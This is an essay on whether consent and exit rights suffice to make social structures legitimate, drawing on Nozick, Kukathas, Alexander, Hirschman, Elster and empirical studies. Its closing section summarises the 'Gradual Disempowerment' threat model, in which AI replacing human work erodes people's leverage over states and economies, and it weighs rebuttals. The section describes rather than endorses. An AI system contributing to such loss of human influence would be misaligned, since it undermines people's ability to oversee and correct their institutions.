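Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022), in *Gaming the future*, apply consent to deals of every kind, not only to where people live. Their first chapter, *1. Meet the Players*, calls situation B *Pareto-preferred* to situation A if someone prefers B and nobody prefers A. People seldom agree to a deal that they expect to harm them, so a long series of voluntary deals should tend to move the world in Pareto-preferred directions. One reader pointed out that if somebody offers to split ten tokens nine to one, and a refusal leaves both players with nothing, accepting is Pareto-preferred. Refusing can still make sense, because people who accept such offers will keep getting them.

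Duettmann (2024), introducing an updated version of the book, counts some institutions as "players" along with people and software. This fits poorly with treating the person as the unit of consent, because a company can agree to a merger that many of its employees oppose.

### Who enforces exit and who pays for it

In Nozick's framework, a central authority stops communities from invading one another and settles disputes between them. It must also protect people who want to leave, but Nozick finds some cases hard, such as when a community has paid for someone's training because he promised to use it there, or when he has a family that depends on him. Nozick doesn't settle what such a person owes or may take with him. The minimal state may not tax some people to help others, so people who leave have to pay their own way or find someone willing to help.

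Kukathas wants the state to be an umpire that keeps the peace. In his view, a community may not hold anyone by force, but it owes nothing to those who leave, and he denies that having a lot to lose makes a person unfree to leave. The losses can be very large. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against several men whom a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled for joining another church. They had worked there for years and wanted a share of its property, but the colony's rules, which they had accepted, gave departing members nothing.

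Alexander's plan is far more generous. A united government, UniGov, has an army and keeps an embassy in every community. Anyone who asks at an embassy gets a free ticket out, and if the neighbours try to stop her or threaten her family, UniGov destroys their city. Taxes cover the cost. UniGov may also charge extra tax to people who raise their children in a community with expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. It also protects communities from unwanted culture, which Alexander calls "memetic contamination". If the people of one island don't want television, nobody may send it to them.

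The *Gaming the Future* programme relies on many powers that check one another, because a single enforcer could break the rules without fear. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, cites the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and made outside powers responsible for defending its terms. (She names France and Spain, but the powers were France and Sweden.) Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players* likewise favours extending this kind of civilisation over putting one powerful AI in charge. These accounts don't include a public fund for people who leave, but Duettmann describes ways to make leaving easier, such as open-source software, which lets programmers quit a company and keep working on the same project.

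### Children and exit knowledge

Children can't consent to the community they are born into, and they may grow up without hearing of any other. Nozick says that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives. He also sees why parents in a strict community might not want their children to know about a sexually free one a hundred miles away, and he doesn't resolve the problem.

Kukathas mostly leaves children to their parents and communities. He accepts that some groups will raise children who can't read, or refuse children ordinary medical care. He doesn't approve of this, but he thinks a state with the power to correct every community would be more dangerous. The overview of *Gaming the Future* and the two chapters that set out its principles have no rule for children, although much of the programme depends on people knowing what they want.

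Alexander thinks a free ticket is useless to a child who is too young to know about it or who feels that leaving would betray the family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and its representative teaches every child a required class about the other communities and how to reach them. This is a large exception to consent, since parents can't refuse the class even if they founded their island to escape such teaching.

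The general requirement is *exit knowledge*, which means that everyone, including children, must know that other ways of life exist and that they may join them. With both exit rights and exit knowledge, a society could permit very hard ways of life. Two groups could even fight a war if everybody on both sides had knowingly agreed to it. One could hope that a community where husbands beat their wives would die out within a couple of generations, because its children would leave once they learned that they could.

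That may be too hopeful. Amish children know that other people live differently, yet most join the church. They may stay because the life is good, or because their upbringing has made it hard to want any other. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should also have asked the children, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. A fourteen-year-old may know that astronauts exist and still lack the schooling to become one, so exit knowledge has to include more than an awareness of other ways to live.

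### The case for relying on consent

The strongest argument for these designs is that they forbid the worst ways for a social structure to spread. An army could not impose a religion on neighbouring peoples, and a state could not conscript people or shoot those who tried to cross its border. Many of the most harmful institutions in history depended on such force, including slavery, which could hardly have lasted if slaves had been free to leave.

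Consent also makes people less afraid of one another. In *1. Meet the Players*, Alice considers a plan that would help her more than it would hurt Bob. If Bob expects her to go ahead without asking him, he has a reason to attack first, and if she expects that, she has a reason to attack even sooner. Both may end up worse off than if neither had acted. A rule against carrying out such plans without the other person's consent removes the reason to attack first, if both trust the rule.

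People who disagree deeply about the good life can accept the same rule. Catholics and Protestants can live in peace without deciding which church is right. Alexander applies this to a dispute about a Christian law school in Canada that planned to forbid its students to have sex outside marriage between a man and a woman. Critics thought the school should not open because its rules discriminated against gay students. Alexander dislikes the rules too, but he thinks the school should be allowed to exist, since anyone who objects can choose one of the many other law schools.

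People also often don't know what kind of life will suit them until they try it. Nozick thinks human beings are too complicated for anyone to design the best community in advance. He prefers a filter, in which people try out many communities, abandon the bad ones and improve the rest. This is a form of selection in which the members judge the results, and they can usually tell whether they are miserable.

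Duettmann also argues that people who think an old institution is useless should build a rival and see who joins, because the old one may do something valuable that they haven't noticed. If it does, the rival will probably fail and little harm will follow. If reformers abolish the old institution by force, they might not be able to get it back.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explains how leaving an institution can change it as well as help the person who leaves. He distinguishes *exit*, which means leaving or buying elsewhere, from *voice*, which means complaining, voting or organising to change things from within. Exit can discipline managers even if they never hear a complaint, because they see falling sales or empty pews. It works best when some people leave quickly and others slowly, because the early departures alert managers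 to the problem while those who stay longer keep the institution going until it is fixed.

A believable threat to leave also gives voice more force. Alexander expects oppressive factory owners to allow unions once their workers can easily move to a cooperative down the road. This has some historical support. When Black workers began leaving the American South in large numbers during the First World War, some employers raised wages to keep them. But the city of Macon, Georgia, charged labour recruiters $25,000 for a licence, and police in some towns took Black travellers off northbound trains. Unless somebody protects exit, an institution's leaders may find it easier to stop people leaving than to treat them better.

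Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers. The customers most likely to complain had already left, and the state covered the railways' losses, so the managers had little reason to improve. Similarly, if the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their best critics.

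East Germany shows both effects. More than two and a half million people left for the West between 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, and Hirschman later argued that this had weakened opposition at home. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans escaped across it. This time the departures encouraged protest. Crowds in Leipzig shouted "We're staying here", and the regime fell within months.

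So the effect of exit depends on whether an institution needs the people who leave. A factory short of workers needs them, but a church with many children and converts can lose its dissenters and become more united. Too few people may also leave to make a difference, because most have jobs, homes and friends where they are. Alexander points out that Americans can choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, and he sees no sign that the states have changed their policies to attract residents.

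### What these designs assume

Rules that protect consent work best against someone who can be caught breaking them, such as an invading general or a father who locks his daughter in. UniGov's army, for example, has to know whose city to destroy. Even the ban on memetic contamination assumes that one community is broadcasting something and another has refused to receive it.

These designs also mostly take people's wants as given. *1. Meet the Players* suggests that *revealed preferences*, the wants that people show through their choices, may be all that a good system needs. Yet the same chapter says that people's intuitions about right and wrong come mostly from factors outside their control. Alexander's opening example, the cigarette advertisement, is a case of this kind because it works by changing what people want. His archipelago lets people escape such influences if they already dislike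 them, but it offers much less to people whose wants those influences have changed.

The arguments against consent-based designs therefore attack a common assumption: that threats come from identifiable parties, acting on people whose preferences are their own.

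## Five arguments that consent is not enough

Defenders of consent-based designs may claim that consent is *sufficient*, meaning that an arrangement is legitimate if everyone in it has agreed to it and may leave. Or they may claim that consent is *necessary*, meaning that no arrangement is legitimate if it binds someone who has not agreed to it. A critic can reject either claim and accept the other. For example, someone might think that a cult harms its members even though they all consent, and also that nobody may break it up by force.

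### Nobody to ask and nobody to punish

1. A rule of consent works on parties who can say yes or no, and whom somebody can penalise for acting without permission.
2. A meme or a pattern of incentives cannot agree to anything, and nobody can penalise it.
3. A company can sign a contract, but any penalty for breaking it falls on people, many of whom had no part in the breach.
4. So a rule of consent has little hold on non-person forces.

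A chain letter cannot promise to stay away from people who don't want it, and a court cannot fine a feud. Companies are a harder case because they can make promises. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, reportedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Coffee (1981) used the remark in *No Soul to Damn* to explain why fines often fail to deter companies from breaking the law.

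A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of conviction exceeds the gain from the crime. If a crime would bring in $1 million and the chance of conviction is 8 per cent, the fine must be more than $12.5 million. A company worth $10 million couldn't pay that, so no fine would deter it. A court could threaten a person in this position with prison. Coffee calls this problem the *deterrence trap*. He thinks it is common, because the victims of many corporate crimes, such as customers of companies that fix prices, never learn that they were victims.

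The people who make a company's decisions may also have different incentives from the company. Coffee imagines a manager who has a 50 per cent chance of dismissal if he misses his profit target. He could meet it by breaking the law, with a 40 per cent chance that the company will be caught. This might be a terrible gamble for the company but not for the manager, since the company's conviction would hurt him only indirectly.

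Large fines also hurt shareholders, lenders, employees and sometimes customers, who may pay higher prices. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm collapsed. Very few of its roughly 85,000 employees had anything to do with the case, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Coffee argues that judges foresee such effects and keep fines low. In a price-fixing case among makers of electrical equipment, General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500, which was less than 0.3 per cent of its net profit for the year.

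The best reply is that the law has other ways to reach a company. Coffee himself recommends prosecuting both the company and the managers responsible. The same evidence often serves against both, and each has a reason to testify against the other. A state can also set conditions in the charter that allows a company to exist. *How and Why Should the Criminal Law Punish Corporations?* (2015) describes how states once used corporate law to oversee a company's structure, purpose and even daily management. *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations* (Thomas, 2019) disputes the common view that *incapacitation*, making an offender unable to offend again, has no place in punishing companies. Regulators sometimes do something similar. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it reformed its management, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.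 The Federal Reserve lifted the bar in 2025.

Some lawyers would still reject punishing a company. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) quotes Albert Alschuler, who thinks that blaming a corporation makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen. But a rule of consent only requires that somebody can stop the company from acting without permission, whether or not the company can be blamed. The Wells Fargo case suggests that stopping a company in this way is possible, if slow.

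The reply is much weaker for creeds and patterns of incentives, which have no charter to amend. The law can act against individual carriers, such as a preacher who cheats his followers, but most carriers have only told a friend something they believe. A defender of consent could say that there is nothing to punish in that case, because the friend was free not to listen. This is a good answer if people's acceptance of a creed reliably indicates that it suits them.

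### Approval that the structure produces

1. A person's agreement is good evidence that an arrangement suits her only if she would be less likely to agree when it did not.
2. Institutions and creeds shape the wants of the people who grow up or live under them.
3. Those that lead people to approve of them tend to last longer, whether or not they serve those people.
4. So people may endorse an arrangement about as readily when it is bad for them as when it is good.
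5. Their agreement is then weak evidence that it suits them.

Suppose half of all communities are good for their members and half are bad, and 90 per cent of the members of good communities approve of them. If 20 per cent of members approve in the bad ones, learning that a randomly chosen member approves raises the chance that her community is good from 50 per cent to 82 per cent. If upbringing raises approval in the bad communities to 80 per cent, the chance rises only to 53 per cent.

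The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster described one way this can happen in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. An *adaptive preference*, as Elster calls it, changes without the person noticing, because wanting something out of reach is unpleasant. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised. Elster used the fable against theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a society could score well by making people stop wanting what it denies them.

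The sociologist Steven Lukes reached a similar conclusion by studying power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three dimensions. One party may win an open dispute, keep a dispute from reaching a vote, or shape what others want so that no dispute arises. His main example came from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not until 1962. The company hardly needed to campaign because its reputation was enough to keep people quiet.

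This is better evidence that people stayed silent than that their wants changed. People in Gary may have disliked the smoke as much as their neighbours did but expected to lose if they complained, or they may have cared more about jobs. The political scientist James Scott argued from his fieldwork in a Malaysian village that poor people often see through the ideas that justify their position, mock them in private and comply because they have to. Where Scott is right, a secure exit helps a great deal, because people already know what they would prefer.

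The obvious reply to Elster and Lukes is that all wants have causes. A woman who leaves a strict church for the city may have been influenced by a novel, a friend or a film, and nobody chooses the upbringing that makes freedom attractive. If having a cause discredited a want, it would discredit hers too. Elster and Lukes therefore need a test that separates objectionable influences from ordinary ones, and there are at least five possible tests.

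**Intention.** An influence might be objectionable if somebody set out to create the want. This criterion counts against cigarette advertising, but also against a teacher who sets out to make children love reading. It doesn't cover the witch panics, which nobody designed.

**Information.** The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This test rules out many desires that rest on fraud or false fear. But someone raised from infancy to feel disgust at a harmless food may still feel it no matter how many facts she learns, and it would be odd to call the most entrenched desires the most rational.

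**Alternatives.** Elster thought that if people know they are free to do otherwise, their wants cannot be adaptive in his sense. The fox could show that he really dislikes grapes by refusing some within reach. This favours consent-based designs, since exit rights and exit knowledge are meant to provide that freedom. Lukes used a similar test when he pointed to low-caste Indians who had converted to religions that promised them equality. But knowing about an alternative does not undo every earlier influence. A man who learned as a boy that people who leave the community go to hell may be too frightened to find out whether he would like life outside.

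**Endorsement.** We could test a want by explaining to someone how she came to have it and asking whether she minds, but a community that can instil a want can also instil approval of how it did so. An Amish woman might learn that her schooling ended at fourteen partly to keep her in the church, and be glad of it. Kulveit's cult members, who want what the cult wants, would probably pass the test too.

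**Conduct.** An outsider can examine how a structure treats doubt, including whether it punishes questions, cuts members off from friends outside, or makes them lose their children if they leave. This test doesn't require anyone to decide what members ought to want. Parekh explains in *Varied Moral World* why that matters. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands, he writes, freely wore the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Anyone who judged by the headscarf alone would have mistaken a considered choice for submission.

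The conduct test is the most practical of the five, and it applies equally to churches, firms and political parties. But it can wrongly flag a monastery that cuts novices off from the world for a year, when that may be what they came for, and it can miss an idea that reshapes people's wants without any coercive behaviour. The test identifies approval that deserves suspicion, but it doesn't show what the same people would have wanted without the influence.

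### Outcomes that nobody would choose

1. A rule of consent lets each person choose what suits her best, given what everybody else is doing.
2. Sometimes the choice that suits each person makes things worse for the others.
3. If everybody makes that choice, everybody can end up worse off than if nobody had.
4. So people can agree to every step and still reject the result.

This argument doesn't depend on people having mistaken beliefs or on their wants having been shaped. Suppose two fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. A farm without a filter pollutes the lake, which costs each of the two farms $250. A filter costs $300. Each cell of the table gives farm A's earnings, then farm B's.

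| | B uses a filter | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A uses a filter | $700, $700 | $450, $750 |
| A does not | $750, $450 | $500, $500 |

Whatever B does, A earns $50 more without a filter, and the same is true of B. So they each earn $500, although both would prefer the $700 they could have had. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, collects more than a dozen situations with roughly this structure and calls them *multipolar traps*. People compete for one thing, somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value, and the rest must do the same or lose. They all end up about where they started relative to one another, but without the thing they gave up. In one of his examples, parents take second jobs to bid for houses near good schools. Once enough parents do this, house prices rise, and the families have the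 homes they would have had anyway but less time with their children.

Not all of his examples bear on consent. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares to break it. A consent-based design already forbids this, because the killing is coercion. It arguably also forbids what the fish farmers do. Without asking, each farmer dirties water that the other uses, so a court could treat pollution as an act that requires the neighbour's permission. The argument works only with cases in which people harm one another without infringing anyone's rights.

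Social media may be such a case. If all of a student's friends use an app, she misses jokes, gossip and invitations by staying off it, but her friends have done nothing that should require her permission. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect among American college students in 2023 in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The main samples had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

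The experiment first measured the smallest payment each user would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a user selected to take part would receive the full offer if it was above her minimum. Asking for more than she needed could therefore lose her the deal but could not raise her pay. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users $47. By the usual standards of economics, the apps were making them better off.

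The researchers then described a larger study, in which one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participating students at the university, including her, would deactivate their accounts. Instead of asking for money, users would now pay an average of $24 to have everyone leave TikTok and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram. Even without payment, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users preferred everyone to leave. The gap between the two valuations measures the cost of being left out, which for the average TikTok user is $55 plus $24, or $79 for four weeks.

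Students given the same choices about map apps wanted substantial payment for everyone to lose them, so the result does not seem to reflect a general dislike of phones. But only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users approached were willing to take part, and those who refused may value the apps more. The mass deactivation also never took place, because the researchers did not recruit two thirds of the students at any university. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of the deactivation at about 45 per cent, so they may have answered partly to express an opinion. A separate hypothetical question gave a different result for TikTok, with only 33 per cent of users preferring a world without it. The experiment is good evidence that many users are in this kind of trap, but the exact share is uncertain.

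The standard reply is that people can escape such traps by making binding agreements, which are themselves a form of consent. If the two fish farmers sign a contract that fines either of them more than $50 a month for leaving a filter off, each does better by using it. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* adds that people often manage without a contract, because they meet the same neighbours repeatedly, care about their friends, and develop norms against cheating. In the country of electric shocks, a family could admit over dinner that they all hated the rule, agree not to kill one another for saying so, and then talk to friends they trusted.

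This is convincing for families and pairs of farmers, but less so for crowds. Nintil also discusses Alexander's version of the lake, which has a thousand farms. Each unfiltered farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter again costs $300. If everyone uses a filter, each farm earns $700, and if nobody does, each earns nothing. A pact benefits its signatories if more than 300 farmers sign, since 301 farms with filters would earn $1 each. But contracts alone may fail, because every farmer can hope that enough others will sign and that he can stay out and earn more.

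The students face the same difficulty. When told to suppose that the researchers had asked every other participant to deactivate for pay, TikTok users still wanted an average of $39 to deactivate their own accounts, and Instagram users wanted $37. Many would prefer to be among the few who kept the app, so a promise to quit together would probably break down. Somebody would have to enforce the agreement, even against students who had never joined it.

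### Growth without coercion

1. Communities differ in how many children their members raise and how many of those children stay.
2. These differences add up over generations, even if everyone may join or leave as they like.
3. A small community can therefore become the majority although most people alive at the start would not have wanted this.
4. Exit rights last only as long as enough people are willing to uphold them, and the new majority may not be.
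5. So consent at every step does not guarantee that a society will keep its variety, or its respect for consent.

Suppose a community starts as 1 per cent of the population. Its members raise three children per adult, or six per couple, and one sixth of the children leave to join the rest of society. Everyone else raises one child per adult. Each adult in the community is then replaced by 2.5 adults inside it and half an adult outside. With 100 people at the start, the numbers change as follows.

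| Generation | Community | Everyone else | Community's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 99.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 100.8 | 6% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 103.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 39.1 | 111.7 | 26% |
| 5 | 97.7 | 131.2 | 43% |
| 6 | 244.1 | 180.0 | 58% |

The community passes half of the population in the sixth generation, after perhaps 150 to 180 years, without forcing anyone to join or stay. It needs no converts, and outsiders would hardly notice the change for the first three generations. The assumptions are close to what researchers report for the Amish.

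The main weakness of this projection is that it holds birth rates and retention fixed for six generations, while real communities change as they grow. In the late 1950s women in Quebec, then a strongly Catholic society, had almost four children each on average. By the early 1970s they had fewer than two, and many people had stopped going to church. A community of farmers that grows 244-fold will also run short of land, and members who take jobs in towns will meet more outsiders.

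Retention matters even more than it might seem, because every child who leaves also adds to the rest of society. If members raise *b* children per adult, a share *k* of them stay, and everyone else raises one child per adult, the community's share of the population approaches

(bk − 1) / (b − 1)

as long as *bk* is above 1. With three children and five sixths staying, this is 75 per cent. If only half the children stayed, the share would never pass 25 per cent, although the community would go on growing in numbers. It would stay below half if a third or more of the children left. Fewer births with the same retention would mostly cause delay. With two children per adult, the community would still pass half, but only in the eleventh generation.

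These calculations show that the projection isn't a forecast, but they don't show that selection will stop. When a community's average birth rate falls, some families usually go on having many children, and some of them may found a stricter community that keeps its young people. The fall in Quebec's birth rate hardly affected the Hutterites on the Canadian prairies. Relying on falling birth rates means assuming that every such group will change before it gets large, which seems too confident after a few decades of evidence.

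The harm this growth would do depends on what the community believes. The Amish rarely seek office and do not want to force their way of life on anyone, but they refuse to serve as soldiers or police, so a mostly Amish society would struggle to staff an army like UniGov's. A community that thought leaving was a crime would be a more direct threat. Nozick's framework forbids it to act on that belief while it is small, but he has no peaceful way to stop it from becoming a majority of voters.

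### People who never agreed

1. Consent can justify an arrangement only to the people who give it.
2. Everyone is born into a community without having agreed to it.
3. By the time people are old enough to agree or refuse, it has shaped their skills, language and attachments.
4. Somebody must therefore make important decisions for children without their consent.
5. People not yet born will also live under institutions that nobody can ask them about.
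6. So consent cannot be the whole basis of a legitimate society.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account of what adults owe to children in this position. He argued that children have some *rights in trust*. A small child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to choose one by closing off the options before she is able to use it. Her parents should therefore leave as many of those options open as they can until she can decide as an adult.

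Taken literally, this is impossible. Parents who spend ten years training a violinist make it unlikely that she will become a gymnast, and children who sample everything may never become good at anything. Some ways of life, perhaps including a deeply religious one, may be available only to people who grew up in them. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that children should learn enough to live outside their parents' community if they later want to.

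*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the case about Amish children who left school early, concerned how much schooling those children needed. According to Morgan (1986), Justice Byron White pointed out that many Amish children later left the community and had to make their way in the wider world. He still voted for the parents because they objected to only a year or two of school. He would have thought differently about parents who refused all schooling.

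Foster (2009) recounts that three other justices in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* expressly disagreed with Justice Douglas's dissent on behalf of the children. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents'. But only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified. Nobody had asked the other two, so the record could hardly have shown whether they disagreed. Asking would not have settled the matter either, because a fifteen-year-old who has never known another life might support her parents out of loyalty.

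The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought these problems were worst for girls. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that a right to leave is worth little unless a person can realistically use it. Many traditional communities give girls less schooling than boys, marry them earlier and teach them to put obedience first. So the people with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to. A woman may also love her family and religion but hate how they treat her, and leaving would mean giving up nearly everything she values.

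The reply is to give children better education and help anyone who wants to leave. Alexander's plan already includes a compulsory class and a free ticket, and it could also offer money, housing and schooling for adults. Footsteps, an organisation founded in New York in 2003, offers counselling and help with education and work to people who leave ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities. Such help can enable people to use a right to leave that they previously had only in theory.

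In *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, Zucker (2022) argues that leaving is likely to cause women more financial and emotional distress. She also thinks that scholars wrongly treat exit and state intervention as the only options, because they overlook the state's part in making members vulnerable. Israel, for example, gives religious courts sole authority over marriage and divorce. A wife whose husband refuses her a religious divorce may be unable to remarry, even if she has left the community. The state could help her by changing its own law, without removing her from her community or forcing the community to reform.

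Help for people who leave also does nothing for people not yet born. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Madison replied that the living benefit from what earlier generations built, and that regular expiry would make property and government insecure. Letting later generations change a rule is a reasonable compromise, but they will judge the rule with wants it helped to form, which brings back the problem of a structure producing its own approval.

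### Sufficient or necessary

Whether these arguments show that consent is not enough depends partly on what it is supposed to be enough for. If the claim is that voluntary arrangements will give people good lives, the social media experiment is a strong counterexample. The students knew what the app was like and used it freely, yet many would have paid to be rid of it. The claim is also doubtful when an institution has instilled people's approval, because that approval can hide the problem from them. According to the growth projection, a society can also satisfy the consent rule in every generation and still lose that rule.

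The arguments are weaker if the claim is only that nobody may interfere with consenting adults. A defender of that claim can admit that TikTok leaves students worse off and still deny that anyone may ban it. This defense doesn't extend to children, because they have not consented to anything. So on either reading, consent is not enough for arrangements that raise children, which include nearly every lasting community.

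To show that consent is unnecessary, a critic has to give a case in which it is right to bind someone who refuses. Children are one such case. A five-year-old may refuse a vaccine, and her parents may refuse to let her learn to read, but somebody has to decide, and any decision will bind someone who has not agreed to it. Compulsory education, the best reply to this argument, still overrides both parents and children. Kukathas avoids this by leaving the decision to parents, but then the parents, rather than the state, bind the child.

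Traps like the thousand farms also give a reason to bind adults without their consent, though only in some cases. Nozick argued against this with an example in which neighbours set up a public address system and each take a day to entertain the others. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but he denies that this obliges you to give up a day when your turn comes. Most people would agree with him, but probably not if the neighbours were maintaining a sea wall and one household refused to pay, since everyone would lose their homes without the wall. Consent seems unnecessary where the stakes are high, the burden is small and fairly shared, and a voluntary agreement is unlikely to work. A law requiring filters on the lake would meet these conditions, but a national ban on an app probably would not.

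The argument about shaped preferences gives much less support for overriding anyone's choice. If upbringing can discredit a woman's agreement, it can equally discredit her refusal, so an official who may ignore one may ignore the other. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what their subjects "really" want can bully them in the name of the subjects' own freedom. Upbringing and institutions shape officials' preferences too. Doubtful consent is a good reason to offer people information, time and a way out rather than to decide for them.

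A community's growth is no better a reason for coercion, since stopping it would mean limiting births, banning conversion or taking children from their parents. Growth may justify one narrower limit, a right to leave that no majority can repeal, although this would bind people who want to abolish the right and never agreed to it.

Nobody can ask some structures for consent, but their consent was never necessary. If List is right that a company has no experiences, its refusal matters only because of the people it affects. A legislature that changes a company's charter despite the company's refusal still has to consider the employees, owners and customers, but it does not owe the company itself a veto.

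## Ways of restraining social structures beyond consent

A legislature can change a company's charter only if judges, officials and police officers carry out the new law. All non-person forces depend on people in a similar way, so people can restrain them by refusing to take part. People have also tried writing restraints into institutions and putting barriers between communities, and some writers want a single authority with power over everyone.

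### Refusing to take part

Around 1550 Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, argued that a tyrant's subjects themselves supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them, so the tyrant will fall if they stop serving him.

In March 1920, soldiers who opposed the new German republic occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and the trade unions went on general strike. Trains stopped, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days.

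The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The mainly non-violent campaigns, which relied on people withdrawing their cooperation, succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the violent ones. Some of this gap may arise because people resort to violence where the regime is strongest.

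Refusal fails when a structure can replace the people who refuse. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, put other officers in charge and cleared Tiananmen Square. Refusal is also a competitive trap, because each worker or soldier is safer if others take the risk of refusing.

Refusing to take part works best against firms, churches and states, which need particular people to do particular jobs. It works less well against a creed, which needs only believers. The creed would end if they all stopped believing, but nobody can organise a strike against it while most of them think it is true. Refusal also does little to stop a smuggling route, because smugglers can easily replace a courier who quits.

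### If AI ended the need for people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this power without any AI system seizing control. Their argument has six steps:

1. States, economies and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
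3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Harm in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
6. People could therefore lose their influence over all of these systems, perhaps for good.

People have implicit influence over a state because it needs them to pay taxes, work, and serve as soldiers and police officers. Workers might strike, and soldiers and police officers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60 per cent of a state's revenue. If half the workforce strikes, the state loses 30 per cent of its income. If AI companies come to supply nearly all the revenue and taxes on wages only 5 per cent, the same strike costs the state 2.5 per cent. Even if people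 can still vote, the government then has less to fear from ignoring the result.

Culture has also depended on people, so a movement that kills or isolates its followers too quickly runs out of them. This limits how harmful it can become. Kulveit and his co-authors think AI could weaken this limit by producing and passing on culture in place of people. The limit was never strict, since even a belief as deadly as the witches' sabbat lasted for generations.

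A healthy state may fail to correct a harmful economy, or a healthy economy a harmful state. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco lobbying, where an industry with enough money can influence the legislators who are supposed to regulate it.

*Rentier states*, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' labour, are cited as a real case of states that can do without their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, uses the same example but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are mostly fairly comfortable. But they have little say in who governs them, so these countries are better evidence that a state can keep people well fed while ignoring their views.

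The evidence that oil strengthens dictatorship is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980 oil-rich autocracies have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to strengthen dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Institutions built while a state needs its citizens can apparently survive when it needs them less, though Norway still relies on its citizens for most work and for its army.

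*Position* proposes that governments tax *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models process, before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax would pay for public services, but it would also shift the source of a state's income from workers to AI, much as oil revenue makes a state less reliant on taxing workers. The law might have to give the money to citizens first and let the government tax them, so that the state still depends on its people.

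Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the argument, because rich democracies spend heavily on them even though they do little paid work. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old too. Neither reason would clearly protect a population whose work nobody needed and whose votes a government could safely ignore.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and his co-authors describe a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people notice what is happening, form movements and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people may decide not to go through. Jedlička expects major social conflict, perhaps well before AI is advanced enough to displace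 most people.

This is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but it doesn't rebut the claim about what happens once dependence ends. A protest movement gets much of its strength from workers and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate. Opposition would therefore be most effective early, when the danger may still seem remote.

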